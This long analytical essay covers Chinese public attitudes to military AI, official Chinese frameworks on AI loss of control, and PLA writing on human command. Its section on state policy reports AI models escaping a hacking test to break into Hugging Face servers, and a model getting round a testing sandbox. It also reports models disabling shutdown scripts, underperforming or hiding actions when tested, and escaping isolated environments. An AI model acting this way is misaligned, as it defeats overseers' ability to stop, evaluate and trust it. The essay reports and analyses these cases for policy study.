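Respondents to a poll about autonomous weapons in general have to imagine the circumstances. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to what they changed in the descriptions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran such experiments on Americans and found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. He describes public opposition as "contextual" in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

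Chinese respondents might not react as Americans do. The American experiments also often used terrorists as the enemy, which may have raised approval. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They varied what respondents read about the risk that a weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

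According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of the study, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, but the summary does not include the size of the difference.

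The similar response to risk is the most informative result about China. A warning about mistaken targets evidently affected Chinese respondents no less than Germans or Americans, which suggests that Chinese respondents start from higher support but weigh this danger much as others do. If they supported these weapons out of patriotism or complete trust in the army, the warning should have affected them less.

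The result on enemies is harder to interpret. The effect was not statistically significant, but it may exist and be too small for the study to detect. Chinese respondents may also have thought of the United States when they read "an aggressive state", and German respondents of Russia. Still, the result makes it less likely that earlier studies found support only because they asked about terrorists.

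### Six military uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. For the paper, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Each respondent rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

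The researchers chose three uses that involve lethal force and three that do not. Within each group, the AI's share of the decision increases from supporting a human's decision, to working with a human in the loop, to acting autonomously. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the AI does | Type of use | China | Taiwan | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.22 |
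| Analyses combat information and recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.52 | 5.36 | 4.99 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.83 |
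| Runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 |
| Average of all six | | 5.39 | 5.30 | 4.88 |

China had the highest average of the nine countries on every use except the last, where Taiwan was slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Chinese respondents rated the first five uses within 0.12 of a point of each other. They found it almost as appropriate for AI to pick targets for air strikes as to find a safe way out of a battle, whereas Americans rated picking targets 0.30 of a point lower than finding evacuation routes. All three publics rated the autonomous defence system lower than AI that only suggests attacks, by 0.42 of a point in China, 0.52 in the United States and 0.22 in Taiwan.

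The survey does not show whether Chinese respondents dislike all unsupervised machines or only unsupervised killing. They gave their highest rating to the drones that jam communications, but they did not see the researchers' labels and may not have thought of these drones as autonomous. They read that an AI system controls the drones, and could easily have imagined an operator watching. Only the last description in the survey states that no human intervenes.

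Even the lowest Chinese rating is about a point above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Only respondents in the United Kingdom rated the autonomous system below 4, at 3.89.

The average and spread of the ratings allow a rough estimate of how many people objected. The standard deviation for the autonomous system was 1.43 in China and 1.97 in the United States. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 15% of the Chinese respondents who answered would have given a 3 or lower, compared with about 34% of the Americans. Ratings on a seven-point scale do not follow a bell curve exactly, so these percentages could be off by several points, but they still suggest that firm objectors were a small minority in the Chinese sample.

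### How far the countries can be compared

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently, so the same opinion might be a 5 in one place and a 6 in another. When Jungherr and colleagues tested for this, the six ratings failed as a single scale and only narrowly passed when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. They advise treating the country averages as approximate. The 0.67-point gap between China and the United States on autonomous killing is probably too large to come from differences in scale use alone, but gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

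Another worry is that Chinese respondents censor themselves, which a comparison with Taiwan helps to check. Taiwanese respondents live in a democracy and have no reason to please Beijing, yet their ratings are close to the Chinese ones, so fear or censorship is not needed to explain high ratings. The causes could still differ between the two places, since many people in Taiwan expect that they might need such weapons against the PLA.

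Missing answers probably make the gap between China and the United States look too small. On the autonomous system, 97 of the 1,000 Chinese respondents gave no rating, compared with 221 of the 1,000 Americans. Across the nine countries, people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the American average probably leaves out more objectors than the Chinese one. Most of those who rated nothing had chosen "cannot assess", which 6.6% of Chinese and 28.5% of French respondents chose for all six uses. Chinese respondents were also more likely to give an opinion in 2018.

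### Enthusiasm for AI in general

Two attitudes predicted support for military AI better than anything else the researchers measured. The stronger predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 of a point more support. The other was hawkishness, the view that military force is sometimes necessary and that one's country needs a strong army. Each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 of a point more support. Chinese respondents had the highest average of the nine countries on both attitudes.

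These figures allow an estimate of why China scores higher than the United States. On all six uses together, the gap between them is 5.39 − 4.88 = 0.51. Chinese respondents rated the benefits of AI 0.69 of a point higher than Americans did and were 0.38 of a point more hawkish, so the two attitudes would contribute

0.69 × 0.45 ≈ 0.31 from benefits, and 0.38 × 0.17 ≈ 0.06 from hawkishness

Belief in AI's benefits would thus account for about 60% of the gap. This estimate applies an average relationship from nine countries to two of them, and a correlation does not prove that one attitude causes the other. But it suggests that Chinese approval of military AI largely reflects a broader Chinese enthusiasm for AI. If so, anything that exaggerates that enthusiasm in surveys, such as panels full of keen internet users, would also exaggerate support for military AI.

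### Why perceived risk goes with more support

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. They measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI will cause widespread unemployment, that people may lose control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that parties will use it to manipulate voters, and that its unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence.

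Among people who are alike in the other attitudes that the researchers measured, including hope about AI's benefits, those who are more worried about its risks are slightly more supportive of military AI. This does not show that worried people in general are more supportive. The effect is also small. Moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top would add 0.6 of a point of support, while the same move on the benefits scale would add 2.7. Worry about risk also does not help explain why China's ratings are so high, since Chinese respondents saw the least risk of any of the nine publics.

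The researchers suggest that the link may reflect strategic necessity. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think that rival states are arming themselves with it, and conclude that their own army needs it too. Or people who report high risks may see AI as important, for both good and ill. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

The data allow a partial test of whether necessity is the main reason for support, and they suggest it isn't. People with more confidence in the international order were more supportive, also by 0.10 per point, and general trust in the major powers made almost no difference. If necessity were the main reason, support should be higher among people who think that international rules no longer work or that the major powers are irresponsible. Necessity fits the data better in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland,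 where people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI.

For China, the natural test of the necessity reading is distrust of the United States. Chinese respondents who distrusted the United States were no more supportive of military AI than those who trusted it. The estimated relationship was slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from zero. The test is imperfect because someone could distrust the United States without believing that it is ahead in military AI, but the result doesn't support the necessity reading for the Chinese public.

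The better evidence that perceived necessity increases support for AI weapons comes from studies of Americans, such as Horowitz's experiments. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) revisited the question with 2,500 US respondents. Jungherr and colleagues cite it as linking perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support. Chinese people may well reason in the same way, but showing this would require Chinese data.

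Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on a scale whatever the question. They would report more risk, more confidence in international rules and more support for military AI, which would create small positive links between all three. Ipsos removed some respondents who gave the same answer to every item in a grid, but that catches only extreme cases. This habit could explain why perceived risk and confidence in the international order have the same small positive effect on support, when the necessity reading implies they should have opposite effects.

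Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a random half of a Chinese sample that the United States has deployed a certain weapon, and telling the other half nothing. If necessity matters, support for the weapon should be higher in the half that was told, especially among people who think AI is dangerous.

### What Chinese respondents reject

Chinese respondents reject lethal autonomy when asked about principles. In the 2026 survey, their agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control averaged 5.49 out of 7. They agreed less strongly that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms (4.80). Across the three statements of principle, they objected less than any other public in the survey, but still clearly leaned towards objecting.

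The remaining statement was that using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable, and Chinese respondents gave it an average of 4.98. They gave the same average to the appropriateness of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Assuming, as before, that the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about 62% agreed that such weapons are unacceptable and about 63% found the defence system appropriate, so at least a quarter of the sample held both views.

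The same thing happened elsewhere, most clearly in Taiwan. These respondents may not have been confused, because the two questions describe different things. The statement of principle uses the words "lethal" and "weapon" without specifying the victims, while the scenario describes a defence system that targets enemy units on a battlefield and mentions no civilians. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they described a defensive system, whereas debates about autonomous weapons are mostly about attack.

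Translation may have softened the scenario further for Chinese readers. In the version used in China, the system works 无需人为干预 ("without needing human intervention"), while in the Taiwanese version it acts in the absence of human intervention. A Chinese respondent could therefore picture an officer who supervises the system but rarely has to intervene, which would put a human on the loop rather than out of it.

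Wording can also explain much of the apparent change since the Ipsos polls. Ipsos mentioned moral and legal implications before asking its question, and 60% of Chinese respondents opposed the weapons in 2018. In 2026, roughly the same share seems to have agreed with a statement that also put the issue in moral terms. The seemingly new approval appears mainly when researchers describe a specific system doing a specific job. The questions differ too much to prove that opinion stayed the same, but the results give little reason to think that moral objections collapsed.

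The year of a survey may still affect its results. Ipsos's results for China moved by 24 points and then by 7 although its question barely changed, but its samples may have caused part of that. Since then, the war in Ukraine has made armed drones familiar, and far more Chinese people use AI. No published series measures Chinese opinion with the same question before and after these changes, so their effect is unknown.

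On average, Chinese respondents reject the idea of a machine deciding alone to kill, but they do not reject any of the six specific uses researchers have asked them about. Those six do not mention the cases people are most likely to reject: civilians near the target, a weapon that hunts particular people, or AI with any part in launching nuclear weapons.

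## How the party and state describe loss of control over AI

Pollsters have barely asked the Chinese public about AI that escapes human control, but Chinese officials have warned about it since at least 2023. The warnings first appeared in diplomatic speeches and a technical committee's documents, and Xi Jinping included one in a major speech in July 2026. Officials now describe loss of control as a real danger whose early signs are already visible, but they have imposed few binding duties to address it.

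### From the United Nations to a technical committee

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That month Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher, warned the Council that AI might cause human extinction. Both statements appear in MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to restrain advanced AI, so it had reason to pick the most encouraging quotations.

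Concern about losing control of AI entered a domestic regulatory text on 9 September 2024, when National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released its first AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), states that the framework's purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China announced in October 2023.

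China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This wording is a paraphrase from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this first version of the framework as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles than to a working tool.

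The second version, from September 2025, describes a more alarming scenario, in which AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Regulators who wait for warning signs would then have little time to act. TC260 also added a governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). According to The Straits Times, an expert later explained on the regulator's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

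Loss of control was still only one of several concerns. According to China Daily, the second version's drafters also worried about falling demand for labour and about the electricity, land and water that data centres use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and see growing concern there about loss of control, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content, meaning the information AI systems give people.

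Similar worries appeared elsewhere in the official system. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, lists "alignment resistance" and self-awareness as frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of a specialist newsletter. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Zeng had already been making the argument abroad for years.

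### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The frameworks are advice about all kinds of AI. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued guidelines specifically for AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. Officials wrote the guidelines, titled "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents", to spread agents as well as to restrain them. A blog summary, *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), counts 33 areas of use in the guidelines, from scientific research to city management.

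Developers have to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an AI agent. If an agent that pays a company's invoices starts sending money to an unapproved account, the developer should already have built a monitor that detects the payment and ways to pause the agent, cut its access to the bank and restore the records. The officials list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

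Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. "Final say" could mean that the user approves each payment before it is made, or only that the user can overrule the agent later, which may be too late.

The rules for filing, testing and certification are stricter for agents used in finance, healthcare, government and the courts. Ranking agents by sector makes sense for ordinary accidents, but less sense for an agent that seeks resources of its own. A very capable programming agent at a small software firm could do more damage than one that books hospital appointments. The developers' duties would also help much less once an agent had copied itself to somebody else's servers, where its operator could no longer reach it.

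### Xi's fast and steady horse

In a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi made four proposals, one of which was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. He called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English version quoted by MIRI. He said AI should "always remain under human control" (Reuters' translation of 始终处于人类控制之下), and that laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response should together ensure this.

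Xi's speech carries far more authority than an ambassador's statement or a committee's framework, but its wording suggests that his speechwriters had read the committee's work. "Preventing loss of control" had been half of a principle in TC260's framework since the previous September, and Xi's call for AI to be humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具) resembles the other half. Both phrases are common in Chinese policy, so the match may be a coincidence.

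Two days later the state news agency explained the speech in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which the military's website republished. The article develops Xi's image of AI as a 千里马, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. Such a horse should run both fast and steadily (既跑得快又跑得稳). Unlike the runaway horse in Zhang's 2023 image, Xi's is a prized animal that needs a good rider.

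Wei and colleagues assure readers that making AI trustworthy does not mean shackling it. They refer once to preventing runaway technology from harming human welfare, but the dangers they describe are biased algorithms, information cocoons and abuse of personal data. They do not mention systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves. They do not mention weapons either, so the article's publication on the military's website is no evidence that the PLA applies Xi's words to its own systems. Xi also called for military AI that month.

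The party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more frightening account on its website a week after the speech. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, opens by announcing that something humanity had long feared had finally happened. In July, two OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had inferred that the servers might hold material about the test. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers.

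Zhong then makes an argument that Western safety researchers would recognise. Zhong says the models were not malicious and were only removing obstacles to a task. But a capable system with many tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined, so making each statement to it safe does not make the overall outcome safe. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real, and proposes governing AI faster while continuing to develop it.

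### Version 3.0: from a possibility to reported cases

TC260 released the third framework on 14 September 2026. Under the regulator's guidance, it had brought together the regulator's own research bodies, other institutes and companies to draft the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This lets specialists put a technical worry into an official document before any minister has spoken about it. Specialists also take wording from political leaders. The third version explains the principle on loss of control with Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, copied word for word, and ends with his phrase about human control.

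The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) said that a future loss of control over AI could not be ruled out. The biggest change in version 3.0 (2026) is that the preface describes a trend already under way. It says that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) in which models improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升). Each improvement can help produce the next, so progress might speed up until people can no longer follow or steer it. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) about whether this trend will outrun human foresight and control.

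They also describe behaviour in existing models. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when told to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
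- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Models broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The drafters name no companies or countries, although the last case closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. They list this behaviour with hallucination among the inherent defects of models, but keep full escape from human control among the "derivative" risks to society. The division is sensible because an engineer can already test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, while nobody can test whether AI will one day compete with humanity for power.

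The framework advises officials to grade each risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then match the response to the grade. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 also wants governments to "actively study" shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which it had already called for in the previous year's version of the framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

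In November *Qiushi* went further than the prefaces or principles of any of the three frameworks. A digest on its website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), states that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan considers the original article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The clause about human survival is hard to read more loosely.

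### American models and the question of blame

One day before TC260 released version 3.0, a government outlet published an article on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chen warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Both models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the model's internal numbers) and lets customers use the model only on the developer's terms.

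According to The Straits Times's account of the article, the danger Chen describes is powerful foreign systems aimed at Chinese networks, which would concern a spy agency even if those systems obeyed their owners perfectly. A Chinese official can therefore sound as alarmed as an American safety researcher while worrying about something else. The two fears can still overlap, since an American agent that escaped its test could attack a Chinese power grid without anybody in Washington ordering it.

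Other official texts mix the two more openly. Zhong blames the Hugging Face incident on the American preference for letting the market lead, with too little attention to safety. TC260 criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque, outsiders cannot easily audit them, and users cannot adjust them. It also lists "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off chips and software among the risks to AI safety, a complaint about American trade policy that is unrelated to loss of control.

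Chinese companies have a commercial interest in this argument, because many of them publish open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But in August Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260, more candid than the minister, acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can then repair every copy.

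### Warnings from Chinese developers

Chinese developers speak less about losing control of AI than their American rivals do, and their best-known remarks are only mild warnings. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", but accepted the need for balance. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes the remarks from Reuters and reasonably rejects Xu's conclusion, because a company that speeds up until it can feel a danger may have little time left to respond.

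DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a company paper that describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy". Thorbecke treats this as a sign that Chinese companies are aware of the problem. It is some evidence of that, but engineers also use the word for ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong file, and a single use of it in a co-authored paper does not show that Liang expects a catastrophe.

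Chinese laboratories sound keen on recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea "a very plain" one. His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence far beyond it. This would explain why company leaders can look forward to the same process that version 3.0 warns about.

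### Two readings of "controllable"

Beijing may take catastrophic loss of control seriously, or it may use 可控 ("controllable") mainly to mean that the party controls AI and that AI is safe enough to develop quickly.

Considerable linguistic evidence supports the second reading. Chinese literature has no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) for AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and "controllable" is at least as loosely defined. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in a party journal of 自主可控 (independent and controllable) AI development, meaning that China does not depend on foreign chips and software (Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)). Yang also insisted that AI is a tool and not a mind, and blamed the panic about machines replacing people on poor understanding of the technology. The May guidelines also promote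 control in the sense of self-reliance, through domestic chips and operating systems.

Officials also include censorship in what they mean by safety. Version 3.0 says that attacks on a model or bad training data may, among other harms, cause the model to output illegal information, a category that in China includes much political speech. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

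But party control and industrial policy cannot explain the more specific passages. A model that disables its own shutdown script or hides its abilities from testers is a problem for any operator, even if it never produces a politically forbidden word and uses no foreign chips. Officials did not need to write about AI copying itself and seeking power if they wanted only to justify censorship, and the three successive versions suggest that the wording was more than decorative. Foreign audiences may account for some of this language, since TC260 publishes in English as well as Chinese, but *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* are aimed mainly at readers in China.

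The more plausible view is that officials believe both that loss of control could happen and that good management can prevent it. The party wants authority over everything, so it has its own reasons to fear a machine that obeys nobody. But officials also appear to think the risk is manageable, which gives them little reason to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable.

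In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide, which would need China's cooperation. The analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The state-run *Global Times* attacked the idea. This reaction is only weak evidence that Beijing thinks the danger isn't real, because a government that feared loss of control could also distrust a pause designed by the leading companies.

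### Tests without known penalties

The state's domestic requirements for companies are better evidence, and they favour the sceptics. Version 3.0 is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told state television that it serves as a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising products (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). Wei and colleagues present the revised Cybersecurity Law as proof that China has brought AI into its legal system, but the law's new clause on AI created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The official guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to the same newsletter.

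Regulators plan to rely on testing. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes three layers, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). In the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data centre, says China urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This gap looks worse because Version 3.0 warns that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. A company that assesses itself with a weak test could unknowingly pass a dangerous model.

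When CCTV News and Xinhua presented version 3.0, neither named a developer that regulators had punished, or a model they had held back, because it might escape control. Regulators may have taken such steps privately. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model would be a good test of whether they will act on this risk. If the regulator delayed such a model until it had reliably obeyed a shutdown command, Beijing would be accepting slower development for the sake of control, which its published frameworks do not require.

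## Who should decide in war: commanders and machines in Chinese military writing

China's internet regulator writes rules for civilian AI, but in the PLA human control is mainly a matter of command, meaning who decides what to attack and who answers for it afterwards. Since at least 2018, writers in *PLA Daily* have argued that machines may advise but a human commander should decide. Meanwhile, the PLA has asked companies for systems that would leave the commander less to do, and Xi has removed many of his most experienced commanders.

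### What PLA writers want from machines

The usual reason for bringing AI into command is speed. An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) lists how long forces took to go from observing a target to acting on it: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, because the last figure describes drones that both find and strike a target. The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓).

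Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) argue in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (*PLA Daily*, 24 November) that people should make the qualitative judgements and machines the quantitative ones (人脑定性、机器定量). In their account, algorithms sort signals within seconds and build a picture of the battlefield. They might, for example, use intercepted communications to infer how a particular enemy commander directs his forces. The system then lists possible plans, with the odds and cost of each. Conditions change too fast for anyone to find the best plan, so the aim is to find one that is good enough and easy to adapt. People remain responsible for strategic judgement, creative thought and weighing values.

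This description gives humans a large role, but Zhang and Meng also want to reduce how much depends on any one person. They write that the art of command need no longer rely on the sudden insight of a few geniuses, because a database of past wars and exercises can store experience for everyone. If an enemy destroys a command post, soldiers, drones and other headquarters should be able to keep a basic cycle of observation and judgement going without it. They conclude that the side with the better system will have the advantage, and no longer the side with more experience. They never explicitly say that the commander should make the final decision.

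How much commanders decide depends on whether they are in, on or out of the loop. According to Lim, *PLA Daily* articles describe these positions as stages in which commanders delegate more and more but keep the authority to intervene. In the last stage, the system is already running without them, so that authority means little.

The phrase "human in the loop" can be vague. In *把握军事智能体建设规律* (*PLA Daily*, 19 August 2026), Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao recommend it for military AI agents under the slogan "human in the loop, intelligent support" (人在回路、智能支撑). But they also want the PLA to decide which steps humans should lead and which the agents should complete by themselves. The slogan could describe a system in which an officer approves every strike, or one in which an officer sets limits in advance and the agents do the rest.

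### Why only a human can bear responsibility

PLA authors mostly defend human command on grounds of responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article whose author argues that AI cannot settle who has authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. If a machine made the decision, nobody would answer for it, because an algorithm cannot explain an order, lose its post over it or go to prison, as an officer can.

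The argument shows that a human has to be responsible, but not that a human has to make each decision. An army could hold an officer responsible for everything a drone swarm does after he launches it, even if he chose none of its targets. That would meet the demand for accountability with the human out of the loop. To rule it out, PLA authors would have to add that nobody can fairly be responsible for a decision he had no real chance to make, and the article that Lim cites does not seem to make that claim.

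Kong and colleagues come close to admitting that human command is not yet a firm rule. They write that when an agent decides to kill, it becomes unclear who should bear the responsibility, and that the PLA must answer this question to win future wars. If human command were already a firm rule, no agent would be making that decision. They also recommend ethical red lines and a mechanism for dividing responsibility between people and machines, which suggests that they know of no adequate mechanism now. Zhang and Yang, the two scientists at the PLA's defence technology university, raised the same question in 2021 in an article that cited only foreign work, whereas Kong and colleagues raise it in their own voice in the Central Military Commission's newspaper.

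They also give a practical reason for keeping humans involved, which may persuade officers more than the ethical one. They argue that commanders who rely on agents will lose their skill, and that if the enemy then disables the agents, the army's fighting power could fall off a cliff (断崖式下降). A *PLA Daily* article had already warned in May 2020 that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions.

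### What Lim's count of PLA Daily shows

The best evidence of how often *PLA Daily* makes a promise is the August 2026 study by Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. He started with more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026, then selected roughly 57,000 by searching their full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and party control.

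Lim then identified themes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly assigned a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it, using phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No human reader or automated classifier sorted the articles.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
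| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Assertions as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim emphasises the raw increase from 45 to 153, but the shares in the last row give a calmer picture. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the paper would have printed about 117 assertions in 2025, simply because it printed so much more about AI:

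2,513 × 45/967 ≈ 117

About 72 of the 108 additional articles, or two-thirds, reflect the growth in AI coverage, and the other 36 reflect a greater tendency to mention the commander's authority. That greater tendency may be due to chance, since random variation alone would produce a difference as large as that between 4.7% and 6.1% about one time in ten.

The increase is smaller still when measured only against articles that link AI to command. Many articles about AI presumably concern subjects such as drone maintenance, where nobody would expect a statement about command. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command "roughly tripled", while assertions of human authority grew 3.4 times, so their share of those articles barely rose. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI did not crowd out these assertions, but the counts are poor evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent on human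 authority.

The method also counts phrases, which may not mean much. The article by Kong and colleagues appeared after Lim's data end, but it would probably have qualified because it contains "human in the loop". Yet it is hardly a clear statement that humans must make every decision to kill. Lim accepts this kind of limit and says the numbers measure how often the paper uses certain framings.

Lim's other main finding is that articles defending human command in operational terms, such as the battlefield or the chain of command, outnumber those that refer to party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against concluding that the party's power is irrelevant, since an officer can defend a political interest in professional language. An officer in an army that belongs to a party may not see political and professional interests as different.

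### The purges and the shortage of experienced commanders

Lim argues more broadly that the PLA praises experienced commanders while it is running out of them. The two commission members who came under investigation in January 2026 were Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Liu's post was then vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites one estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership positions have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

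Nobody outside the leadership knows why Zhang and Liu were purged. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees the purges as aimed more at absolute political control of the PLA than at corruption. Analysts also disagree about the effects. According to Lim, Joel Wuthnow argues that the disruption is temporary and that the greater danger will come in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders with less standing will find it harder to restrain Xi. Rob Pierce expects scripted exercises and inflated reports of readiness.

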